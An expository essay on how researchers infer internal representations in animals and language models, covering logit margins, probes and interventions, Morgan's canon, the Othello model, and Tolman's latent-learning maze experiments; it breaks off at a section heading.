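# Behavioural Tests for Internal Representations in Animals and Language Models

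## What a representation is and what counts as a language model's output

Behavioural tests for internal representations are experiments that try to infer what information an animal or a machine holds inside from what it does. Psychologists have run such tests on animals for about a century. Researchers now run similar ones on language models, the programs behind chatbots, and can also look at the numbers inside them. The most informative results tend to be dissociations, in which two measures of the same system conflict. For example, an animal may act as if it had learned nothing in one setting but show in another that it had. A representation here is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong.

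Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a small language model 1,200 logic problems. Each problem listed some premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a one-word answer on whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions followed; in the other half, a single change of meaning, usually an added or removed negation, made the conclusion invalid. The model answered YES to every problem. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on numbers that the model computes while it processes a problem. The classifier sorted about 90% of the same conclusions correctly when tested on forms of argument that were not in its training data.

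Neither the answers nor the classifier's score is enough to establish whether the model represents validity. The answers alone suggest that it does not, since approving everything without checking would have done equally well. The classifier's score alone might suggest that it does, but the researchers built the classifier, and its success at finding a difference between two sets of numbers does not mean that the model uses that difference. To get further, one has to know what happens inside the model between the question and the answer.

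### From text to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model in the logic study, Qwen3-0.6B, has about 0.6 billion adjustable numbers, called weights, and a list of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The model turns each input token into a vector, a long row of numbers that is at first the same wherever that token occurs. The vectors then pass through 28 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds to a token's vector some information from the tokens before it, drawing more from the relevant ones. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention can add information about "class" to the vector for "it". This design is called a transformer. The numbers it computes at each layer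 and each position in the text are its activations.

At the top of the stack the model takes the vector at the last position and computes from it one score, or logit, for every token on the list. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens j. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

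A language model's output can be measured at several places, and the measurements may not agree. In an invented example, a model gives YES a score of 5 and NO a score of 2 on one problem, then gives YES 5 and NO 4 on a second. Greedy decoding writes YES both times, so the text alone doesn't show any difference between the two problems. But the answer margin, the score of YES minus the score of NO, is 3 on the first problem and 1 on the second. The ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the margin, so YES is about 20 times as probable as NO on the first problem and less than 3 times as probable on the second.

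Researchers can obtain a model's text answer in more than one way. In a forced choice, they restrict the model to the two answer tokens, and the sign of the margin determines the answer. They can also let the model write freely and search the text for a YES or a NO, though it may contain neither. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family got 94.3% of the logic problems right under forced choice but 84.8% in free text, mostly because 113 of its 1,200 free answers contained neither word. A claim that a model "failed" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it concerns the probabilities of the next tokens or the text drawn from them.

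The weights come from training. In pretraining, engineers have the model predict the next token in a large body of text, about 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen3 family, and after each prediction they adjust the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, and after a question it may well produce another question, as an exam paper would. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train it on requests paired with good answers, and then on people's rankings of competing answers. For its smaller models, the Qwen Team relied instead on distillation, in which a small model learns from larger, already post-trained ones.

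All of this training is based on the model's output, so it shapes the activations only through their effect on that output. Villuri and colleagues point out that training on human preferences, for example, does not directly supervise the internal states. Information can build up in those states without appearing in the model's answers.

### Probes and interventions

The classifier in the logic study is a probe. To build one, researchers choose a layer and a position in the text, record the activations there for many inputs with known labels, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

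Grammatical number is a simple example. "The keys to the cabinet" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular, so a model that gets the verb right has somehow kept track of the subject. Researchers can feed the model many such openings, train a probe to distinguish singular from plural subjects, and test the probe on new sentences.

Researchers often measure a probe's success by its AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen member of one class higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The validity probe reached 0.96 at layer 18.

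A high AUC means that a simple classifier can use the activations to distinguish the two classes, but it does not show which difference the classifier uses. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe still reached 0.82, although nobody can judge validity without premises. Some of the signal must come from how plausible a conclusion sounds by itself. Even when a probe finds exactly the right property, the model may not rely on it, just as the wear on a staircase carries information about how many people have climbed it that the climbers do not use.

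For this reason researchers also intervene, changing an internal state directly and observing the effect on the output. In the grammar example, they remove the information about singular and plural from the activations and leave the rest as intact as they can. If the model then picks the wrong verbs where it used to pick the right ones, it was using that information. Millière and Buckner report that erasing number information in this way impaired agreement between subject and verb, and they count this as strong evidence that the model uses the information. Researchers can also push a state from "singular" towards "plural" and check whether the verb changes to match. In the logic study, Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they describe their probes as correlational.

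### Encoding, use and expression

A system encodes a property when its internal state carries information about that property, even if the information has no further effect. It uses the information when its later processing depends on it, so that changing the state would change what the system does next. It expresses the information when an observer could recover the property from the output. The readout is the step that turns encoded information into an answer or an action.

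A model can use information without ever stating it. For example, it can rely on a plural subject to choose "are" without writing anywhere that the subject is plural. Whether a model expresses information depends on which output is examined. In the logic study, the written answers never vary, so they express nothing about validity, but the token probabilities may.

Villuri and colleagues say a model "knows" validity to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from the activations. This is a generous use of "know", because it describes only encoding and ignores whether the model uses the information. Most philosophical accounts of representation also require use and the possibility of error. The results on the 1,200 problems are good evidence that the model encodes something close to validity, but not yet that it represents it.

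### Competence and performance

Linguists faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance. In cognitive science, competence now means what a system knows, and performance means what it does when something prompts it to show that knowledge (Firestone, 2020, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*). An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and one who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

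"Knows" is an awkward word for a language model, since whether it knows anything may be the question. In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) therefore define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. For example, a student may pass a test by cheating, or fail it because of nerves despite being competent.

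Their main example of a needless failure comes from Hu and Frank, who tested language models on grammar in two ways. They asked the models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences, without asking a question. Comparing probabilities often produced better results. Judging sentences is a separate task, and a model can do it badly even when its probabilities follow the grammar quite well.

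Psychologists who study learning have an older distinction that overlaps with this one. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in behaviour or knowledge that supports later retention and transfer. Performance is what can be observed during or immediately after training, and it fluctuates. Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner, leading learning theorists of the 1930s and 1940s, each had a pair of terms for the contrast. In research on human memory, Tulving and Pearlstone later distinguished available information, which is stored, from accessible information, which can be retrieved at a given moment. Chomsky's distinction has a different emphasis, because competence is what a system could do if nothing interfered, wherever the capacity came from, whereas learning is specifically the result of experience.

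### Why a missing response is weak evidence

Behaviour was the main evidence in animal research partly because researchers had little else to use. A rat cannot report what it has learned, and methods for following the same neurons over many days are recent. Some researchers also restricted themselves to behaviour on principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes behaviourism as in part a reaction against reading human thoughts into animals, a mistake researchers cannot make if they consider only the links between cues and behaviour. Few accept this restriction now, but researchers still often test hypotheses about animal minds by predicting what the animal will do.

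According to the psychologists Miller and Grahame, most researchers who studied learning assumed that an animal's behaviour accurately reflected what it had learned. Edward Tolman and his colleagues showed that even a well-trained animal does not display its knowledge unless it wants the reward. Miller and Grahame write that researchers then kept their assumption and added only that the animal must be motivated.

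The proviso is not enough. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick a tube for water after one tone and to hold back after another. Early in training the mice licked after both, 96% of the time after the right tone and 81% after the wrong one, and an observer would have concluded that they had not yet learned the difference. The researchers then took the tube away for a few dozen trials in the middle of a session. Without it, the same mice licked after the right tone 93% of the time and after the wrong one only 19%. The errors returned when the researchers put the tube back. (The researchers call the trials without a tube "probe trials", which are unrelated to probes of activations.) Rats and ferrets on other tasks also did better when no reward was available.

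Why performance improves without the tube is open to dispute. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* reproduced the improvement in people and attributed it to a weaker general bias towards acting, not to the unmasking of learned associations. According to OneNeuro (2025), a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins University, later work from Kuchibhotla's laboratory suggests that some apparent mistakes are exploration, in which the animal tests the boundaries of what it knows. But a weaker urge to lick could make the mouse respond differently to the two tones only if it had already registered a difference between them. On any of these accounts, the indiscriminate licking concealed that the mouse had registered this difference.

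Often the obstacle is more mundane, such as the choice of reward, the testing conditions or the sample size. In an experiment recounted in *What animals do not do or fail to find*, people chose to wait two minutes for a larger food reward only 20% of the time, while chimpanzees did so 70% of the time. People became more willing to wait when the reward was money, so the first result was weak evidence of whether they could. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects that a series of studies comparing apes with children tested the apes in cages and the children outside them. Small samples also make effects easy to miss. *Beyond the null* cites a review in which only 10–20% of studies of animal behaviour had better than an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

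Showing that a subject has knowledge despite failing a test takes another test that removes the suspected obstacle, and that test may instead suggest that the knowledge is missing. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may only have poor motor control. When psychologists measured where infants look instead, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support. Firestone takes this to show that they knew about gravity all along. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone writes that, with the vocal obstacle removed, one can feel safer in concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

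## What an internal state must do to count as a representation

With the tube out of reach, the mice in the tone experiment licked mostly after the right tone, so some internal state must have differed between the two tones. That state could have been a representation of which tone signals water, or just a habit, a connection from one sound to one movement that reward had strengthened. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several criteria for telling such cases apart, some for animals and others for language models, and not all of them apply to both.

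### The simpler explanation

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental capacity if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head between the railings in various places, lift the latch by accident one day, and come to do it more directly over the following weeks. A passer-by who saw only the result might have concluded that Tony understood latches, but trial and error was enough to explain it. Trial and error would have been a much weaker explanation if Tony had opened an unfamiliar kind of latch at the first attempt.

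Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon. They usually take the lower capacity to be association, which links a stimulus to a response, or one stimulus to another, through repetition and reward. Morgan later added that researchers may appeal to a higher capacity if they have independent evidence that the animal has it. So the canon is a starting assumption that experiments can overturn. It is less useful when nobody can say which explanation is simpler, for example when thousands of separate associations or a single map would produce the same behaviour. This problem is acute for language models, because their billions of weights can store a great many associations.

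For language models, the corresponding rival explanation is a look-up table, a stored list that pairs inputs with outputs. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats representation as an explanation that must do better than this one. A multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 contains no answer to 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and can combine them should produce one. Researchers can therefore choose between the two explanations by testing a model on inputs unlike any it was trained on.

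One of Yetman's examples is an experiment on colour by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty colour codes, each made of three numbers, with the colours' names. All sixty came from one part of the spectrum, and the model then had to name codes from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had shuffled codes and names at random. Since the model might have memorised real pairs from its training text, they also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the distances and directions between colours the same. The model scored 36%, although memorised pairs would not have helped.

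A defender of the look-up table can make it less rigid. Suppose a translation program groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. It would group "kitty" with "kitten" and translate it as *chaton*, even if it had never encountered the word. Yetman replies that such a program compares inputs with stored representations of their features, so it is no longer an alternative to the representational explanation. This seems right, but the program represents letter pairs, not cats. Ruling out a plain list shows that a system represents something, though perhaps not what the researchers had in mind.

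### When the stimulus does not fix the response

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez proposed that an explanation of behaviour needs representations when the stimulus alone does not determine the response. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and it also pecks at a red mark on a stick. An observer can predict the peck from what is in front of the chick, so an internal picture of the parent adds nothing to the explanation.

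Yetman uses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many conditions, moving differently each time. Explaining this behaviour in terms of muscles and nerves requires a new explanation for each route, whereas a single explanation based on the squirrel's goal and its sense of where things are covers all of them.

Bermúdez's rule is good at excluding reflexes but may let in too much. A hungry rat presses a lever for food and a sated one ignores the same lever, so the lever alone does not determine the response, but hunger is not obviously a representation of anything. In a doctoral thesis, Aguilera raises a related objection to Bermúdez and several other philosophers, arguing that the behaviour of some agents calls for a computational explanation but that this does not justify crediting them with minds. This objection is weaker against representation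 in the modest sense, which does not require a mind.

The rule needs a looser reading for language models. A model given the same text twice computes essentially the same token probabilities both times, and the written answers differ only because of sampling. Read literally, the rule would imply that no language model ever needs representations, because the stimulus always determines the response. A looser version asks whether any simple feature of the text predicts the answer. No such feature reliably predicts the verb after "The keys to the cabinet" and similar openings, so a model that chooses these verbs well satisfies the looser rule.

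### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) worked out how to test parts of a language model for three conditions that many philosophers accept: information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. The tests start by dividing the model at some layer. The layers below produce a pattern of activations, and the layers above turn it into an output.

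The information condition has a standard mathematical form:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If Z is the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, and half of the subjects in a set of sentences are singular, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected cross-entropy error cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so if that error is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A high error doesn't show that the information is absent, because a better probe might still find it. Some states clearly fail the condition, however, such as a model's starting vector for "cat", which carries no information about the word before it.

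To test whether the model uses the information, Harding would intervene to remove it. Researchers can follow every calculation in the later layers but do not know how those layers decode the property, so Harding uses a range of successful probes as stand-ins. These probes must be simple enough to resemble what the later layers could do, and Harding counts the information as reduced only if all of them become less certain. The intervention could also damage information about other properties that the same activations may carry, so researchers can check whether probes for those properties still work. Even if the output does not change, the model may have been using the information, because another pathway may have been enough to produce the same answer. Yetman compares this to a house set alight by lightning and a grease fire at the same time.

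The importance of use is clearest when an internal pattern resembles something in the world. Abdou and colleagues found that language models give similar activations to the names of similar colours, so that distances among the activations partly match distances among the colours. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, objects that such matches are easy to find. One might be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else, such as the way people use colour words. Williams contrasts this with place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in several models of route planning the rat uses these links to find the shortest way to a goal. If those models are correct, the rat's success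 depends on the match between cells and places, and this is part of what makes the cells a representation. The colour study did not show that anything in the language models depends on the match it found.

The third condition, the possibility of error, can't be explained by causes and effects alone. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes do too. If the state is about whatever triggers it, then it is about "flies or bees" and is never wrong. Philosophers commonly avoid this result by appealing to function. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, its function is to detect flies, and a response to a bee is an error. For a language model, training can take the place of evolution, since it preserves internal states that help produce good predictions.

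Millière and Buckner describe how to look for a misrepresentation. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject and the model picks a plural verb. Researchers check whether a probe classifies the activations as plural. If so, they shift the activations towards singular, disturbing as little else as possible, and see whether the verb changes. If the model now picks the singular verb, that is evidence that it had misrepresented the subject's number. If the probe instead classifies the original activations as singular, the mistake more likely arose in the readout, after the model had encoded the number correctly.

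On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so makes robust behaviour possible, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Robust behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman regards these four conditions as sufficient together but does not commit to their being necessary, and does not include misrepresentation among them. They also apply more widely than Harding's conditions, which concern one task at a time. For example, a map of Toronto should help with any trip across the city, not only the one that researchers tested.

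The argument against including misrepresentation is that accuracy alone does not explain success. In Yetman's examples, a driver who holds a perfect map upside down will fail consistently, and one whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will do well by staying on the highways. Both points are sound, and they count against measuring representation by success. They give little reason to accept representations that could not be wrong about anything, because the second example assumes that a map can be wrong about the side streets.

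The philosopher Colin Allen held that to have a concept, an animal must be able to detect some of its own errors, not just make them. Concepts demand more than representations do. Allen and Hauser (1991) proposed experiments to test whether a concept underlies the way animals behave towards dead members of their own species. Behaviour that looks like an understanding of death can have a simpler cause. Worker ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to oleic acid, a chemical that corpses give off. When researchers dab it on a live ant, the others carry that ant out too, even though it is visibly moving. Ants usually separate the dead from the living fairly well, but they give no sign of noticing when they get it wrong.

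In *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), Allen set out three signs that an animal has a concept. The animal distinguishes members of a category from other things, detects some of its own mistakes in doing so, and learns from them to distinguish better. He argued that only an internal representation can explain how the animal detects its mistakes, because to do so it must have some standard for the category that is separate from its first response.

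Young vervet monkeys show how hard the second sign is to establish. They give the eagle alarm call at harmless birds and even falling leaves, and grow more selective with age. But adults' reactions could have produced this improvement by shaping the call the way reward shapes a habit. Better evidence would be a young monkey that calls at a pigeon, looks again and stops before any adult reacts. In language models, the nearest candidates are error signals in the J-space, the set of internal directions that are each tied to a word and make the model more likely to say it, now or later.

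Detecting errors is too strict a requirement for representation in general. The frog's state can be wrong about a bee whether or not the frog ever finds out. Allen offered the three signs as good reasons for attributing a concept, and did not claim that having a concept requires them.

### What belief adds

A belief is a representation of something as true. Someone who believes that a shop closes at six will leave home in time, tell a friend the same closing time and expect to find the door locked at seven. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an internal state of a language model must meet four conditions to count as belief-like.

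- Accuracy: the state should track truth, at least on matters where one would expect the system to be right. Some truth probes have failed here because they did not carry over to negated sentences.
- Coherence: the states should fit together. A model that internally marks both "the door is open" and "the door is not open" as true does not meet this condition.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work across subjects. It would not be enough to have one probe for geography and an unrelated one for chemistry.
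- Use: the model should rely on the state to produce its output, which a successful probe alone does not show.

According to Millière and Buckner, Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that the methods available at the time did not meet this standard. A state can still represent something without meeting it. For example, a state can represent whether a subject is singular or plural and guide the model's choice of verb, even if the model has no general way of marking claims as true.

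### A model trained on Othello moves

The case philosophers discuss most is a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello and described in a 2023 paper. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs it traps, so one move can change the colour of several earlier discs. The model received millions of games only as lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, without the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves 99.99% of the time.

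The researchers then retrained the model after removing the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. When they tested it on games of all kinds, 99.98% of its moves were legal. As Yetman argues, memorised games could not explain this, because the model had never encountered many of the positions.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But they were non-linear, so they could do more computing of their own than linear probes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) raises the possibility that the activations contained only the list of moves, and that the probe learned the rules of Othello during its own training and used them to work out the board.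 In that case, only the probe would have contained the state of the board.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. With these labels, simple linear probes worked. The task explains this, since the model has to predict moves for both sides in turn, and whether a move is legal depends on who owns which discs. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one move later. If the model stores ownership, the same internal value stands for black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe applies the same weights on every turn, so it cannot recover the colour, but a non-linear probe can do so by combining ownership with whose turn it is.

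The linear probes had thus failed earlier more because of the researchers' categories than because of the model. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite the relabelling as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. The warning is fair, although in this case the researchers found the better labels by looking inside the model.

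Nanda and colleagues then added a vector to the activations at each layer to switch one square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, without changing the list of moves. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This answers the worry that the board existed only in the probe's calculations, because researchers could not then have used it to steer the model's moves.

The Othello model therefore meets the conditions of information and use, and Yetman's requirement of robust behaviour. It nearly meets the condition of error, because during the intervention the internal board doesn't match the actual game and the model's predictions follow the internal board. The probes' error rate of 1.7% doesn't measure misrepresentation, since a probe can misread a square that the model represents correctly. A more direct test would start from one of the model's own rare illegal moves, look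 for a square that the probe classifies wrongly, correct that square in the model's internal state and see whether the model then predicts a legal move.

The results are mixed on the criteria from animal research. The legal replies depend on the whole game so far, not just the latest move, so the case fits the looser reading of Bermúdez's rule. But nothing in these experiments suggests that the model detects its own mistakes, as Allen would require; an outside procedure corrected them during training. The model is also a poor candidate for belief. Its board states are accurate and it uses them, but it handles only one game, so there are no other subjects on which to test uniformity.

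Nanda and colleagues then found that late in a game the model often settles on its next move before it has computed the state of the board. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the model can do without the board state. Others reported in 2024 that the model computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but whose combined result is usually right, rather than by one consistent method. The board states still carry information and affect the moves, so there is still a case for representation, but for a patchwork of representations rather than a single coherent model of the game. Millière and Buckner also say there is no evidence that the model plans by playing out future moves internally.

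Othello was a convenient subject because researchers knew the true state of the board at every step. Ordinary language models deal with an open-ended range of subjects. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied related methods to one of these models, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the feature to ten times its original value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise would not have and even described itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks such features appear to meet all four of his conditions. The experiment shows that the feature can drive the output, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use, because its value was raised so far.

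### Behaviour first or internals first

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers who look for beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models have chosen the wrong starting point. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as settled for practical purposes, whether or not one believes it. For example, a traveller may think that the bus to the airport takes twenty minutes, but plan on forty when catching a flight and twenty when meeting a friend at the airport café. The evidence about the bus is the same both times, but the stakes differ. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant from one situation to another, while acceptances change with the stakes.

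A probe trained on sentences labelled "true" and "false" is too coarse to distinguish beliefs from acceptances. At best it separates what the model treats as true from what it treats as false, and both beliefs and acceptances fall on the "true" side. Friedman and Duede add that acceptances also influence predictions, can occur across topics and have to be coherent to some degree, so they could satisfy much of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and observe what the system does.

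Friedman and Duede would therefore begin with behaviour across many contexts, which for a language model are mostly conversations. Researchers can vary the model's training and instructions, the wording and purpose of the prompts, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. Friedman and Duede base this approach on an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers first mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They learned that prey produce much narrower signals only after observing the fish hunting. Applying these narrower signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

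Friedman and Duede's argument shows that a successful truth probe is not enough to establish belief, but it leaves open whether internal methods can distinguish belief from acceptance. Researchers could record activations while varying the stakes and the evidence, then check which internal states change with the stakes and which with the evidence. Friedman and Duede call designing such a dataset a research task in itself, and so admit that it may be possible. Their argument also concerns beliefs, desires and intentions, so it has little bearing on the more modest claim that the Othello model represents its board.

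Yetman concludes that no behaviour is enough by itself to show that there is a representation either. In Yetman's example, a driver, Maha, has to collect the children from school on the way home from work, by a route she has never taken. If she arrives home with them, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. Testing her from more starting points would make some of these explanations less likely, but it would not prove that she used a map.

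Goldstein and Levinstein had already given something like a reply to the demand that behavioural evidence come first. They accept that there is much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but add that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". They expect this access to make up for much of the shortage for anyone who holds that beliefs are internal states with a certain role. The access is a real advantage over neuroscience, where no one can record every relevant quantity in an animal's brain, change one and run the same moment again.

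However, researchers have perfect access only to the numbers. As Harding points out, they can have a complete account of what a network computes and still know very little about how it handles higher-level properties. In the Othello case, everyone had the same activations, and the simple probes worked only once someone had thought of "mine" and "yours". The intervention, too, was judged a success because the predicted moves changed, which is a behavioural result. Goldstein and Levinstein establish that researchers can test hypotheses about internal states more directly in language models than in animals, but not that internal access can replace observing what the model does in different situations.

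A small change in the wording of a question can lead a language model to give a very different answer. In the published version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein describe this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One possible response is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has a stable belief but does not always say what it believes. The answers alone are consistent with both responses. An internal state that stayed the same while the answers changed would favour the second, provided that intervening on the state also changed what the model wrote.

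## Latent learning in rats and in language models

Latent learning is learning that does not show in behaviour until the learner has a reason to use it. In the classic experiments, rats went through a maze for days without finding food and kept taking wrong turns. Once they found food, they soon did as well as rats that had found it from the start. Researchers have recently looked for the same pattern in language models. One team concludes that the models mostly lack latent learning and another concludes that they show it, but the two teams tested very different things.

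### Three groups in a maze

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, of the University of California, sent hungry rats through a maze once a day. At each of six junctions, one path led onwards and the other to a dead end, and entering a dead end counted as an error. One group found food at the end of every run. A second group ate later in the home cage and first found food in the maze on day 7. A third first found it on day 3. In the latter two groups, errors hardly fell until the rats had their first meal in the maze, then fell steeply.

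In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik used a longer maze with 14 junctions and added a group that never found food. The labels in Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* show that all three groups were hungry, so they differed only in what was at the end of the maze. The always-fed rats found food on every run. The experimenters took the never-fed rats out when they reached the end, according to Simply Psychology's *Latent Learning*. The late-fed rats had the same treatment for ten days, then found food from day 11 onwards.

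Most learning theorists of the time thought a rat improved by forming connections between stimuli and responses. Their favourite analogy, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, was a telephone switchboard that couples incoming signals to outgoing movements. If only reward strengthens these connections, the late-fed rats had learned nothing by day 11, and their errors should then have fallen gradually, as the always-fed rats' errors had from day 1. Tolman expected rats to learn the layout just by walking through it, and to use that knowledge once there was food to reach. If he was right, their errors should have dropped almost as soon as food appeared.

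The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors each day, while the never-fed rats kept wandering into dead ends, as Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes. The late-fed rats first found food on day 11, and their errors dropped almost at once. On day 12 they did as well as the always-fed rats, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Simply Psychology reports that they reached the end even sooner than the always-fed rats.

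Before the run on day 12, the always-fed rats had completed eleven rewarded runs and the late-fed rats had completed one. The always-fed rats had completed one rewarded run before day 2, and they still made many errors that day. The late-fed rats made fewer errors after one rewarded run, and this advantage has to come from their ten earlier runs without food. Rats don't simply improve suddenly on their twelfth run, because the never-fed rats did not. The never-fed rats may have known the maze just as well as the others, but nobody could have told this from their errors.

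The late-fed rats had therefore stored some information about the maze and used it later, which meets two of the three conditions for a representation. The experiment did not test the third condition, that the stored information could be wrong. Researchers could test this by swapping a path and a dead end between runs. A rat that relies on what it stored should turn into the new dead end without hesitating.

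### Rewards nobody intended

*Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted as errors two claims that many textbooks make about the result. One is that it proves learning needs no reinforcement, and the other is that a map in the rat's head is the only possible explanation.

A maze without food may still contain rewards. A rat may like exploring somewhere new, getting out of a dead end, or leaving the maze for its home cage, and each of these could reinforce correct turns a little. But whatever small rewards the rats received were not enough to make them run well before day 11. The objection therefore weakens the case that rats learn without reward, but has little effect on the case that they learn without showing it in their behaviour.

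Hull's later stimulus–response theory can account for the sudden drop. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that Hull wanted to calculate the exact probability of each response from quantities such as habit strength, drive and incentive. His later theory multiplies these quantities. Suppose that after ten days of mild rewards, a rat's habit of making the correct turn at a junction has a strength of 0.6, and its habit of making the wrong turn 0.4. With drive held constant and an incentive of 0.1, the tendencies to make these turns are 0.06 and 0.04, so close that chance fluctuations will often reverse them. Food raises the incentive to 1, and the tendencies become 0.6 and 0.4. The rat now mostly makes the correct turn, although its habits have barely changed overnight.

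These numbers are invented, but the argument is good. It explains the drop in errors without a map, and it is consistent with Tolman's distinction between learning and performance, because the habits existed before they had much effect on the errors. The evidence for latent learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rats represented the layout of the maze, since a set of habits, one per junction, would have been enough to produce the drop.

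Another rival explanation is that the ten days only made the rats comfortable in the maze. A rat that is new to a maze may be frightened or distracted, and a calm rat might learn much more from its first meal there. But a calm rat would still not know which way to turn at any of the 14 junctions, so it would have had to learn nearly the whole route from the single rewarded run. Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting another group spend the ten days in a different maze. Those rats would be just as used to mazes but would know nothing about this one.

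Later experiments gave mixed results, especially when researchers changed the rats' needs instead of adding food. In one design, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water, and they headed for the right place when they later became hungry or thirsty. In another, thirsty rats explored a maze with water in one arm and food in the other. In several of these experiments, the rats did not choose the food arm when they later became hungry. A strong need may narrow what an animal takes in, so these rats may not have learned where the food was. Evidence for latent learning has been stronger in experiments that carefully removed stray rewards and other confounding factors.

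The evidence for a map came mostly from other experiments. In one of the best known, from 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. Many rats took the path that pointed towards the food. Kim reports in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to reproduce this result, and argues that stimulus–response principles may explain it better. These failures concern shortcuts, not latent learning. Tolman may also have meant less by a "map" than later readers assume. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that Tolman's 1948 paper on the subject continued a debate among behaviourists and did not reject behaviourism.

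### Learning while cells are nearly silent

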